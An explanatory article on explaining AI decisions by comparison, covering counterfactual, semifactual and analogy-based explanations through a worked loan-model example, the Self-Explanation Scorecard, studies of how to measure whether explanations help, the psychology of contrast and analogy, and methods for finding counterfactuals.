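# Explaining AI decisions by comparison: counterfactuals, analogies, and successes set beside failures

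## What does it mean to explain an AI decision by comparison?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the decisions of automated systems understandable to the people who use them or live with the results. Many of these systems, especially neural networks, reach a decision through so many internal steps that a full description would help almost nobody. An explanation by comparison omits most of these steps and compares the decision with what the system would have decided if the input had been different, with a similar case, with the system's behaviour in other circumstances, or with the cases it gets wrong. Whether this counts as an explanation depends largely on what people can do with it, particularly whether it helps them predict what the system will do next.

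### One refusal, six explanations

A small invented loan model makes the differences easy to see. It computes a score from three facts about an applicant, with income and loan in thousands:

score = −1 + 0.05 × income + 0.2 × years in job − 0.08 × loan

The model approves applications that score 0 or above. An applicant earns 40,000, has been in her job for two years and wants to borrow 30,000. Her score is −1 + 2.0 + 0.4 − 2.4 = −1.0, so the model rejects her application, and she wants to know why.

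The bank could give her the factor weights. A factor weight is how much a change in one input factor moves the system's output. Here the weights are 0.05 for each thousand of income, 0.2 for each year in the job, and −0.08 for each thousand borrowed. The weights, the constant and the cut-off completely describe a model this small, so anyone with a calculator can use them to predict every decision. Few real systems are this simple, and even here she would still have to work out what the weights mean for her own application.

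A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise, for example, "With a loan of 17,500 the model would have approved you." An income of 60,000 or seven years in the job would also have been enough on its own. Every such statement has a fact and a foil. The fact is the decision the model made, here refusal, and the foil is the alternative the person has in mind when she asks "why?", presumably approval. The decision boundary between the two is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. For this model, it consists of all applications that score exactly 0.

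A semifactual explanation, by contrast, states that a given change would *not* have altered the decision. For example, "Even with an income of 50,000 the model would have refused you" is true because the score would still be −0.5. This may be discouraging to hear, but it could keep the applicant from taking a second job to reach an income that wouldn't change the decision.

An analogy-based explanation points to a similar case or a familiar situation and shows what matches and what differs. The bank might tell her that the model also refused a man who wanted the same 30,000, earned 38,000 and had three years in his job. Compared with her, his extra year raised his score by 0.2 and his lower income lowered it by 0.1, so he scored −0.9, barely above her. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne, Gruen and colleagues, 2020), a formal catalogue of explanation types, lists a closely related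 type called "case-based", which presents actual prior cases to support the system's conclusion.

Other comparisons cover more than a single application. A condition is a set of circumstances, such as a group of cases, a setting or the wording of a prompt, under which a system's behaviour is measured for comparison with its behaviour under another condition. For example, among people with two years in their job, the model's income threshold is 60,000 for those who want 30,000 and 28,000 for those who want 10,000. The weights are the same in both groups, and only the threshold differs. In more complicated systems, the weights can also differ between conditions.

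The last kind of comparison contrasts the model's successes with its failures, so the bank needs to know whether past applicants repaid their loans. Suppose two earlier applicants each earned 40,000, had one year in the job and wanted 28,000. The model gave both a score of −1.04 and refused both. They borrowed elsewhere; one defaulted and the other repaid in full. The one who repaid had just changed employers after fifteen years in the same trade, and the model counted her as a newcomer. Our applicant can now ask whether her own two years in the job also leave out earlier experience. This comparison helps her predict when the model's decision will be a mistake, though not what the model will decide.

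### What a comparison can carry

Comparing two cases can explain a decision by isolating its cause. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, liken a contrast to a scientific experiment: if only one thing varies and the result changes, that thing caused the change. Two inputs that differ in only one respect are called a minimal pair. The applicant's form with a loan amount of 30,000 and the same form with 17,500 are a minimal pair, so the loan amount must account for the difference between refusal and approval. The applicant and the man with the 38,000 income are not a minimal pair, because they differ in two respects.

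The inference holds for the pair, but people tend to extend it to other cases. Suppose the applicant tells a friend that the model approves loans of 17,500. The friend has also been in her job for two years but earns 30,000. She applies for 17,500, scores −0.5, and is refused. The counterfactual was true but local, meaning that it described one decision, and the two of them read it as a general rule. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews evidence that people regularly take explanations to mean something other than what was intended, including an argument that simplified local explanations lead users to overestimate how well they understand the model. It also raises the question of whether people notice when an explanation lacks the information they want, or fill the gap with an assumption of their own.

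Some critics go further, arguing that counterfactuals have no explanatory value because they supply no causal model of how the system works. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller, Klein and colleagues (2023) reply that this treats an explanation as complete once it is delivered. In their view, a counterfactual shows users that they can explore the system and how to do so, especially near the boundary where a small change alters the result.

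The loan model suggests that both sides have a point. One counterfactual gives the applicant a single point on the decision boundary. If she has all three (17,500 for the loan, 60,000 for the income, seven years for the job) and knows that the model adds up weighted factors, she can work out that 20,000 of income counts for as much as five years in the job or 12,500 off the loan. That is enough to predict every decision the model will ever make, but no counterfactual contains the fact that the model is a weighted sum. Hoffman, Miller and their co-authors similarly concede that contrasts may only be useful to someone who already has an idea of the system's typical behaviour, and that a series of failures may otherwise just frustrate people and create distrust.

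### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

This argument rests on the view that people explain a system to themselves, working out how it behaves from whatever material they are given. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), reports that deliberate self-explanation improves learning, whether the learner starts it unprompted or an instructor asks for it. It also helps against the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's habit of believing that they understand complicated things better than they do. If that is right, it makes sense to judge an explanation by the material it gives people to reason with.

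*Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) presents a scale based on this idea, developed for DARPA's explainable AI programme. Mueller and Veinott's paper describes the early version, which has eight levels, from no explanation to diagnoses of the system's failures. The seventh level, "Comparisons", includes analogs (with their similarities and differences highlighted), counterfactuals, and contrasts of choice logic or factor weights, either between conditions or between successes and failures. Almost everything the bank could tell the applicant, apart from the plain list of weights, belongs at this level.

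A revision, *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), cut the scale to seven levels and split up "Comparisons". It moved the contrast of failures with successes to Level 3, "Instances of Failures", and counterfactuals and semifactuals to Level 6, "Exploration", where the user can see whether and how the decision would change if some feature changed. It no longer mentions analogs by name, but it places explanation by a nearest neighbour, the most similar known case, at Level 2. The table matches the two versions by content and gives the number of systems at each level in the scoring exercise reported in the revision.

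| Early version | 2023 version | Systems scored there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | Null (no number) | – |
| 2. Features | 1. Surface Features | 9 |
| 3. Successes | 2. Instances of Success | 3 |
| 4. Mechanisms | no separate level | – |
| 6. Failures | 3. Instances of Failures | 2 |
| 5. AI Reasoning | 4. AI Reasoning | 6 |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | 5. Diagnosis of Failures | 0 |
| 7. Comparisons | 6. Exploration (and partly 3) | 12 |
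| no counterpart | 7. Interactive Adaptation | 2 |

For that exercise the researchers searched the literature on explainable AI and found 165 articles. They kept the 33 that described a system and showed explanations a machine had produced. One article described two systems, so they had 34 to score. They gave each system the highest level that any part of its explanation reached. Two raters working independently agreed on only about half of the cases, and discussion raised that to 70%. After a third rater joined and the team rewrote some of the definitions, agreement between pairs of raters rose to between 70% and 87%. The raters reached 100% only by discussing the remaining disagreements, so we don't know how well new raters would agree if they used the finished scale without such discussion.

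The table's counts come from adding up the individual entries, which put 14 systems, or 13 reports, at Levels 6 and 7. The paper's own conclusion puts 11 reports there. Either way, the distribution has two peaks, one for systems that only show which features mattered and one for systems that allow some kind of "what if".

The 12 systems at Exploration do not all explain by counterfactual, though. Level 6 includes a loan system that generates counterfactuals like the one in the example above, but also a data display that let users move a slider to get a longer or shorter description. An intensive-care system that did show counterfactual rules was placed at Level 4. Two image-retrieval systems have nearly identical descriptions, in which the user marks which of the returned pictures really belong to the class, yet one was placed at Level 6 and the other at Level 7.

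No system scored at Level 5, diagnosis of failures. One self-driving system offered diagnoses, but it scored at Level 6 because it also let users explore. ShadowBox, a company that offers the Scorecard to developers as a design aid, describes a top level in its undated page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Quotient*. At that level, the system identifies reasons for its failures, and users can manipulate it to infer diagnoses. The company says it has no real-world example of this level.

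The levels are ordered by a judgement about how much each kind of material supports a person's reasoning, not by experimental results, so the order does not show that counterfactuals work better than lists of features. Mueller and colleagues say explicitly that the order is not a claim about which level will work best in a given case. The early version ranks examples of failures above the system's reasoning, but the revision ranks them below it. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* leaves open whether higher levels give users better mental models, and notes that only 11 of the 165 articles in the original set reported experiments with human participants.

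### How to tell whether an explanation helped

Those experiments need something to measure, and researchers have settled on several things that sound alike.

A prediction test measures understanding by having a person predict the system's decision on new cases, or on altered versions of a case already seen. Predicting decisions on new cases is called forward simulation. For example, after seeing her explanation, the applicant is told about someone with an income of 50,000, four years in the job and a loan of 20,000, and has to predict the result (approval, at 0.7). In counterfactual simulation, she starts from a case whose outcome she knows. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people an edited version of the case and asked what the model would do with it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) instead has people change an attribute themselves to flip the decision, which is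 closer to the original proposal by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim.

These tests are easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal point out that many explanations reveal the answer. Anyone who reads "with a smaller loan the model would have approved you" knows that the model refused, so predicting the refusal proves nothing. Scoring is also difficult when there are many possible outcomes. Someone guessing between two outcomes is right about half the time, but in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict which of 36 squares a game-playing program would take next. Almost everyone is wrong almost all the time on such a task, so a real difference between two explanations can go undetected. They propose giving partial credit based on how highly the program rated the square the person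 picked.

Other studies measure the person's own decisions, such as whether a loan officer makes better loans when shown the model's recommendation and an explanation. A closely related measure is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The easiest measure to collect is rated satisfaction, where people report how good, clear or helpful they found the explanation.

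These often don't rise together, and some of the reasons are arithmetic. Suppose the model refuses ten loan applicants and is right about eight. One loan officer follows it every time and gets eight decisions right, but catches neither of its errors. Her colleague catches both errors but also overrides two sound refusals, so she gets eight right as well. An explanation that only makes people more inclined to agree with the model would lead the second officer to decide as the first does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was correct.

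Their own experiment distinguishes predicting an AI's decisions from understanding them more fully. They gave 200 people charts of a signal over time, with a highlighted stretch that supposedly showed what a simulated AI had based its decision on. The participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without it. The researchers had built the AI's rule themselves, so they could set the highlighting's accuracy at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance.

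Some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. For example, someone could believe that the loan model refuses anyone who asks to borrow more than half their income. That rule fits the applicant's refusal and the approval of the person with an income of 50,000 and a loan of 20,000. But it wrongly predicts approval for an applicant with an income of 20,000, one year in the job and a loan of 5,000, whom the model refuses with a score of −0.2. A short test may not include such an applicant, so how well a prediction test measures understanding depends on which cases it includes.

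Ratings are a less reliable measure. In an exploratory analysis by Baer and colleagues, which deserves some caution, people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which users of real systems cannot check. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance, and that users were satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a similar split, with perceived explainability strongly related to trust but only modestly to task accuracy. People sometimes seem to notice the gap. In a loan-decision experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), one participant remarked that the explanation made deciding easy but that they were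 unsure how reliable it was.

Of these measures, the prediction test comes closest to measuring what the refused applicant needs before she reapplies. The loan officer also needs to know which refusals are mistakes. She may be able to predict every refusal the model makes and still not know this, unless somebody has shown her the two applicants who both scored −1.04.

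## How do people reason with comparisons, and which alternative do they have in mind?

When the refused applicant asks the bank "Why?", she is comparing the refusal with something she hasn't mentioned, perhaps the approval she hoped for or her sister's successful application. A useful answer depends on which comparison she has in mind. Philosophers and psychologists were studying questions like hers long before anyone had to explain an AI system. Their theories of contrast, "if only" thinking and analogy describe what people do with a comparison once they have one. The theories are less help in identifying the comparison, because a system with several possible decisions often can't determine which one the person expected.

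### Why this and not that?

The oldest of these ideas is the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill set out in *A System of Logic* (1843). Minimal pairs rely on its reasoning that if two cases differ in only one respect and turn out differently, that difference is the place to look for the cause.

Real cases rarely meet such a strict standard, and the philosopher Peter Lipton (1990) proposed a looser rule in *Contrastive Explanation*. Under this rule, the difference condition, we have to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q to explain why P happened rather than Q. His example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If Jones had syphilis and Smith didn't, that explains why Jones rather than Smith got paresis, even though most people with syphilis never develop it. But Jones's syphilis doesn't explain why Jones got paresis rather than Doe, who also had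 syphilis.

The right explanation of the loan model's decision also depends on the comparison. Our applicant earns 40,000, has been in her job for two years and wants to borrow 30,000. The model refused her but approved her colleague, who has the same income and years in the job but asked for 10,000, with a score of 0.6. It also approved her sister, who asked for 30,000 and earns 39,000 but has been in her job for ten years, with a score of 0.55. If the applicant wants to know why her colleague got a loan and she didn't, the answer is the size of the loan. If she is thinking of her sister, the answer is the years in the job. Her sister's income also differs, but it is lower, which counts against her sister and so can't explain the approval. If the applicant asks about her colleague and the bank talks about years in the job, it describes the model correctly but doesn't help her, because she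 and her colleague have both been in their jobs for two years.

Tim Miller (2019) brought this literature to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. He argued that people's "why" questions are nearly always contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that explanations of AI decisions should be contrastive too. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for contrastive explanations, both drawn from the same literature. A contrastive question reveals what the person expected, and so where the gap in their knowledge is. The answer can also be shorter, because it can omit whatever the two outcomes share.

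### What people change when they think "if only"

The difference condition starts from two outcomes. Psychologists have also asked which facts people mentally change to get from one outcome to the other.

In a 1982 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car at a crossroads on his way home from work. Some read that he had taken an unusual route that day, others that he had left work unusually early. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "If only", people tended to change whatever had been unusual, imagining that he had taken his normal route or left at his normal time. Nobody mentioned that he would also have lived if he had reached the crossroads a few seconds sooner.

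People's habits may therefore lead them to imagine a different alternative from the one a program would calculate. If our applicant normally borrows small sums and asked for 30,000 just this once, she will probably first imagine having asked for less, though seven years in the job would also have got her an approval.

The psychologist Ruth Byrne proposes that people think at first of one possibility when they hear "because", but of two when they hear a counterfactual. "The model refused you because you asked for 30,000" brings to mind a loan of 30,000 and a refusal. "If you had asked for 17,500, the model would have approved you" makes the applicant think of the smaller loan and the approval, and also of what really happened, which the sentence doesn't state.

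Santamaría, Espino and Byrne (2005) gave people either a counterfactual, such as "if there had been roses there would have been lilies", or the corresponding plain conditional. People read that there were no roses and no lilies faster after the counterfactual than after the conditional. They read that there were roses and lilies about equally fast after either sentence, which suggests that the counterfactual brought the first possibility to mind without displacing the second.

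The second possibility gives the applicant something to compare her case with, but she has to keep both possibilities in mind and remember which one is real.

### Lining up two cases

To understand an analogy, people first have to work out which parts of one case correspond to which parts of the other. In her structure-mapping theory, first published in 1983, Dedre Gentner proposed that they do this mainly by matching relations. When an atom is compared with the solar system, the electron corresponds to a planet and the nucleus to the sun, although neither looks like its counterpart. They match because, in both systems, the smaller thing goes round the larger one because the larger one attracts it. According to the theory, people prefer matches between connected relations like these to isolated similarities.

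Matching relations also changes which differences people notice. Gravity holds the planet, and an electrical force holds the electron. The two forces play the same role, so the difference between them stands out once people line up the solar system with the atom. Psychologists call this an alignable difference. The sun's heat has no counterpart in the atom, so people tend to ignore it.

Edwards, Williams and colleagues, in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, describe an experiment by Hoyos and Gentner (2017) in which six-year-olds had to explain why a model building with a diagonal brace was strong. Some children saw only that building. Others also saw one without a brace, which looked either very similar or quite different. The children who saw the similar pair were the most likely to mention the brace and to apply the idea of bracing to a new problem that looked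 nothing like the buildings. The dissimilar pair also differed in the brace, but children had a harder time finding that difference among all the others.

### Does explaining make people compare?

Edwards and colleagues studied what people do when asked to explain. They ran three online experiments with drawings of eight robots, four labelled "Glorp" and four "Drent". Participants had to work out what made a robot one or the other. Some obvious features gave a rule that was right for six of the eight robots. For example, most Glorps had rectangular bodies and most Drents had round ones. Two other rules fit all eight robots but were harder to spot. One was that every Glorp had feet with pointed bottoms and every Drent had feet with flat bottoms, though no two robots had the same feet.

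In the first experiment, 157 people studied the robots for 640 seconds while responding to prompts. Some explained why a given robot was a Glorp or a Drent, some listed the similarities and differences between two robots of the same kind, some did both, and a control group wrote down their thoughts. Prompts to explain made people more likely to discover a perfect rule, while prompts to compare made them less likely to. Afterwards, participants rated how much comparing they had done on a scale from 1 to 7. Those prompted only to explain gave a higher average rating (5.51) than those prompted only to compare (4.47).

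This is less strange than it sounds, because explaining why a robot is a Glorp means considering why it isn't a Drent, which requires looking at the other robots. Participants could also see all eight robots the whole time, so they compared them whatever their instructions were. The control group's average was 4.95.

The researchers suspected that comparing pairs had distracted people from the overall pattern. Someone who compares a Glorp with triangular feet to one with diamond-shaped feet will probably conclude that feet are irrelevant to whether a robot is a Glorp. If the same person has to account for all four Glorps, they may start to think of the feet as pointed. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 497 people and asked some of them to compare all four robots of a kind together. Those people discovered a perfect rule significantly more often than people who compared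 pairs. People who had to explain why all four robots were Glorps did even better.

The advantage of comparing groups over comparing pairs is uncertain, however. A third experiment, with 284 people, found only a small difference in the same direction, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.34). The experiment gave stronger evidence about explaining. Prompting people to explain led them to report more group comparison, and those who reported more were more likely to discover a perfect rule. This increase in comparison accounted for part of the benefit of explaining, though that finding depends on how well people recalled what they had done.

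A pair of loan decisions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the applicant knows only that the model refused two other people. One earned 40,000 and wanted to borrow 28,000, the other earned 20,000 and wanted to borrow 5,000, and both had been in their jobs for one year. She might well conclude that the model turns down anyone who has just started a job. Seeing one more case would correct this impression, because the model approves, at 0.5, someone who has also been in their job for one year but earns 50,000 and wants to borrow 15,000.

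Asking people to explain also has risks. Edwards and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made learning worse when there was no perfect rule and people had to remember individual cases. Those trying to explain kept looking for a pattern and disregarded the exceptions. That could be a problem for users of an AI system whose behaviour is irregular. In another study they cite, people who had to explain were more likely to find the foot rule if the robots were labelled "indoor" and "outdoor", presumably because it makes sense for a robot's feet to depend on where it works. The labels made no difference to people who studied the robots freely. Someone trying to explain a loan model may similarly favour whatever rule they would expect a bank to have.

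Richey, Zepeda and Nokes-Malach (2015), in *Transfer Effects of Prompted and Self-Reported Analogical Comparison and Self-Explanation*, used more difficult material to test comparing examples against explaining them to oneself. They gave 101 psychology students booklets about electric circuits, with worked examples. One group compared pairs of examples side by side, another saw them one at a time and explained each to themselves, and the rest read the researchers' explanations. The groups differed most clearly on questions that required them to learn about a related topic from a new text. The students who had compared examples got 57% of these right, against 66% for the self-explainers and 69% for those who had read explanations. Only the gap between 57% and 69% was statistically significant. On the questions furthest from the original examples, the groups did about equally well.

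I would not rely much on the exact figures, because the questions within each part of the test did not measure the same thing very consistently. But the result is a reason not to assume that showing people two cases side by side will teach them more than a plain explanation.

Comparison did better in a study by Gadgil, Nokes-Malach and Chi (2012), which both teams discuss. The students had mistaken ideas about how blood circulates. They learned more from comparing an expert's model with a wrong model that matched their own idea than from explaining the expert's model alone. Richey and colleagues point out that seeing the flawed model may have helped, rather than comparing the two. Either way, the students already believed one side of this comparison, which wasn't true of the robots or the circuits.

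### When the system does not know what the person expected

People who explain things to each other try to take such beliefs into account. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, went through 73 recorded cases of people explaining things, with a particular interest in complex systems and technologies. They arrived at two separate models of the process. Global explaining is about how a device works. Local explaining is about why it did something surprising. In their account, a person who explains something well considers what the learner already knows and checks whether the learner is satisfied. (Satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding, as the experiments on ratings showed, but a dissatisfied learner does at least tell the explainer to try again.)

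If a local explanation begins with the listener's surprise at a decision, the listener must have expected something else, and that expected outcome is the foil. When a model can only approve or refuse, the foil is easy to identify, because someone surprised by a refusal expected an approval.

It is harder to tell which alternative a person has in mind when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose the bank changes the loan model so that it refuses applications that score below 0, offers the standard interest rate from 0, and offers a reduced rate from 0.5. A man who earns 50,000 and has been in his job for two years asks for 20,000. He scores 0.3, gets the standard rate and wants to know why. If he expected the reduced rate, the bank should tell him that he would have got it with a smaller loan of 17,500. If he expected a refusal, perhaps because a friend got one, it is more relevant that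 the model would have refused him a larger loan of 24,000.

The system could ask the person which alternative he has in mind, or it could guess. Buçinca and colleagues say that most existing methods guess by using the model's second choice, and they object that this alternative may never have occurred to the person.

### Predicting what the person would have chosen

Buçinca and colleagues instead train a second model to predict what people would choose. In their experiment, participants read about an invented person and picked the best of seven kinds of exercise for that person. For example, Natalie is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates (the fact), and the model of human choices predicts that most people would pick resistance training (the foil).

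Both models score an exercise by how well it fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, with a weight for each feature. One set of weights comes from an expert's rankings and the other from the choices of 20 people without special training. To build the explanation, the program compares the two exercises on each feature, using the expert's weights:

difference = expert weight × (fit of the AI's exercise − fit of the foil)

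Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilates scores 3 for flexibility and 1 for muscle building, resistance training scores 0 and 2, and they tie on everything else. Pilates is then 3 points ahead on flexibility and 1 point behind on muscle building. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, uses these differences to explain that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The explanation omits the indoor setting and the intensity because they don't distinguish the two exercises, much as the difference condition would require.

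The program uses the human weights only to choose the foil. It doesn't compare them with the expert's weights, so people can learn from the explanation why pilates is better for Natalie, but not that they habitually give too much weight to muscle building.

The researchers recruited 800 people online and analyzed data from 628. Everyone did five tasks without help, then 14 tasks in one of five groups, then five more without help. One group never had an AI. Another received "unilateral" explanations, which gave all the reasons for the AI's choice and mentioned no alternative. The other three groups received contrastive explanations. The foil was the predicted one in the first of these groups, a random exercise in the second, and the participant's own answer, which they had to give first, in the third. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on four of the 14 tasks.

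| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | Correct during the 14 tasks | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |

The first column of figures measures what people had learned, taking into account each person's score on the first five tasks. Those who saw the predicted foil did significantly better than those with unilateral explanations, 47% against 39%. This is a real but modest improvement of 0.4 of a question out of five. The predicted-foil group also felt they had more choice in what they did.

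Nothing else improved much. Accuracy during the 14 tasks was about the same with contrastive and unilateral explanations, and in every group it was below the 71% that people would have scored by accepting every AI recommendation. None of the explanations made people noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support got only 14% of the tasks right, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same tasks. The study's design made bad advice hard to reject, because the wrong recommendation was always the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the foil was another wrong answer.

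It's also uncertain whether the benefit came from predicting the foil. A random foil produced 41%, which was not significantly different from the predicted foil's 47% (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible alternative in this task, which would not be true of a random medical treatment. The participant's own answer, which is by definition the right foil, also did no better than the predicted one. But participants in that group saw the explanation only after they had committed to an answer, and they got a unilateral explanation when they agreed with the AI. They also felt less competent and less free than the people who saw a predicted foil.

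The model of human choices correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer in 69% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. People often disagreed with each other, so a single model of the average person could not have done very well, and Buçinca and colleagues think a model of each individual would do better. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about openness to other viewpoints also benefited more from predicted foils. They got 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

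The experiment used a single task, recruited people online, and tested them only immediately after the training. It measured whether they had learned to choose exercises, not whether they could predict what the AI would recommend. The AI agreed with the expert's weights on ten of the 14 tasks, so people who learned those weights presumably also got better at predicting the AI, but not at predicting its mistakes.

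### Telling people what will surprise them

Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose a way to answer without guessing the foil. In their example, a household robot has helped someone bake a birthday cake and has put it outside on the patio table. The owner asks, "Why did you put the cake outside?" The robot could answer that the cake has to stay cool. This is true, but it fails the difference condition because it's an equally good reason for putting the cake in the fridge, where the owner probably expected it to be.

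The owner might be surprised because she doesn't realise the cake is too big for the fridge. Or she may know that but think the patio is warm because she hasn't been outside. Or she may know that the cake won't fit and the patio is cold, but object to keeping food outdoors. Spillner and colleagues argue that if the robot reasons from explicit facts and rules, and its conclusion surprises her, that reasoning must include a fact or rule she doesn't share. They call this the "uncommon ground". The robot should find the item most likely to be news to her and mention that one, even if it can't tell where she expected the cake to be.

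To estimate what the user doesn't already know, the robot keeps a record of its interactions with her and of her situation and preferences. If she remarked an hour ago on how cold it was outside, the temperature is unlikely to be what surprised her, and the size of the cake becomes a more likely cause.

Unlike the method of Buçinca and colleagues, the framework of Spillner and colleagues needs no collection of other people's choices and adapts to one person from the start. It does need a history with that person, so it suits a home robot better than a bank that sees an applicant once. It also needs reasoning that consists of separate facts and rules. Spillner and colleagues think it could extend to machine-learning models, but they develop it for systems that reason with explicit symbols, and a neural network has no list of premises for it to go through.

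Neither method can resolve a disagreement that arises because the person knows something the AI doesn't, which Spillner and colleagues acknowledge can happen. If the owner knows that the neighbour's dog gets onto the patio in the evenings, the robot can search everything it has stored without finding the problem, and telling her about the temperature won't make her less worried about the cake. The robot can only find out by asking her. In the exercise experiment, having to answer first left people feeling less competent, but they had to commit to a choice and then read why the AI's was better. The robot could ask the owner "Where did you expect it to be?", which is much easier to answer.

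## How is a counterfactual explanation found, and which one should be shown?

The refused loan applicant presumably had an approval in mind, so the bank knows the foil. It still has to decide what to tell her, because the model would have approved many applications that differ from hers. She could have asked for 17,500 or for 5,000, or earned 60,000, or changed all three facts a little. Most methods look for the smallest change that would have led to approval, and the result depends heavily on how they measure the size of a change.

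### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the method that many later ones build on. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without having to describe the inside of the system. Their method searches for an alternative input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

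λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her original application, f(x′) is the model's output for the alternative, and y′ is the output she wanted. The squared term penalises missing that output. The penalty is zero for an exact match and grows quickly as the miss gets larger. The last term, d, is the distance between the alternative and the original, so it penalises large changes. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a miss counts compared with distance.

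For our applicant, the target y′ is 0, the lowest score the model approves, and her application scores 1 below it. Suppose that changing the loan by 10,000 counts as a distance of 1. With λ at 1, leaving the application alone gives a total of 1, all of it penalty, and cutting the loan to 17,500 gives 1.25, all of it distance. A loan of about 25,300 gives the lowest total, 0.86, but it scores −0.63, so the model would still refuse it. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ step by step. The best loan is about 18,300 when λ is 10 and about 17,600 when λ is 100. The search stops once the score is close enough to the target.

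The search is much like training a neural network, except that the algorithm adjusts the input instead of the network's weights. It can get stuck at an alternative that no small step improves, even though a better one exists further away, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

### Nearest on which scale?

Years in a job and income are measured in different units, so changes in them need a common scale before they can be combined into one distance. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each factor by that factor's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, and add up the results. For income, the median absolute deviation is the median of how far each person's income is from the median income. A change of a given size therefore adds less to the distance when people differ widely on that factor.

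Suppose the typical spread is 10,000 for income, two years for time in the job and 10,000 for the loan. The table shows how large each single change is relative to these spreads, and how large it would be if the spread of loans were only 5,000.

| Change that reaches approval | Size of change | Cost if loan spread is 10,000 | Cost if loan spread is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40,000 to 60,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 2 |
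| Time in job from 2 to 7 years | 5 years | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Loan from 30,000 to 17,500 | 12,500 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

On the first scale, the loan change is nearest, so the bank tells the applicant about the 17,500 loan. The second scale might belong to a bank that uses the same model but whose customers mostly ask for loans of similar size. On that scale, the income change is nearest, so that bank tells her she should have earned 60,000, even though the model treats her application the same way.

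In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that such a scale is somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure reflects how much money, effort or time the change would take her.

The way the method adds up the changes also affects which counterfactual it finds. Adding their absolute sizes, as Wachter and colleagues do, tends to concentrate the change in a few factors. Squaring each scaled change first would favor several small changes over one big one. The nearest approval for our applicant would then be an income of about 44,800, about 2.8 years in the job and a loan of about 22,400, which is hard to explain briefly.

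Wachter and colleagues show how much these choices matter, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average result. When they squared the changes and ignored the different scales, the answer for one student included an impossible earlier grade average of −1.6. When they used scaled absolute changes, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, from 48.0 to 32.4.

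The search also returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4, because it treated race as an ordinary number, although the data recorded it only as 0 for white and 1 for Black. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the result closer to the student's original data. The counterfactuals for both Black students then included being white. That is useless as advice, but it would be valuable to a student who wanted to challenge the prediction.

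### Changes that make sense and that a person can make

Later methods add conditions to the search. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives a general form that covers many of them. These methods look for the smallest change that flips the decision, considering only inputs that could plausibly occur and changes that are feasible for the person.

Plausibility matters most for complicated inputs such as images. A neural network may change its answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that such a picture, called an adversarial example, is formally equivalent to a counterfactual explanation. A search for the smallest change that flips the output could produce either. They argue that the two differ in whether the change is meaningful. A loan applicant can understand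 "a smaller loan", but a faint pattern of altered pixels would explain nothing to her.

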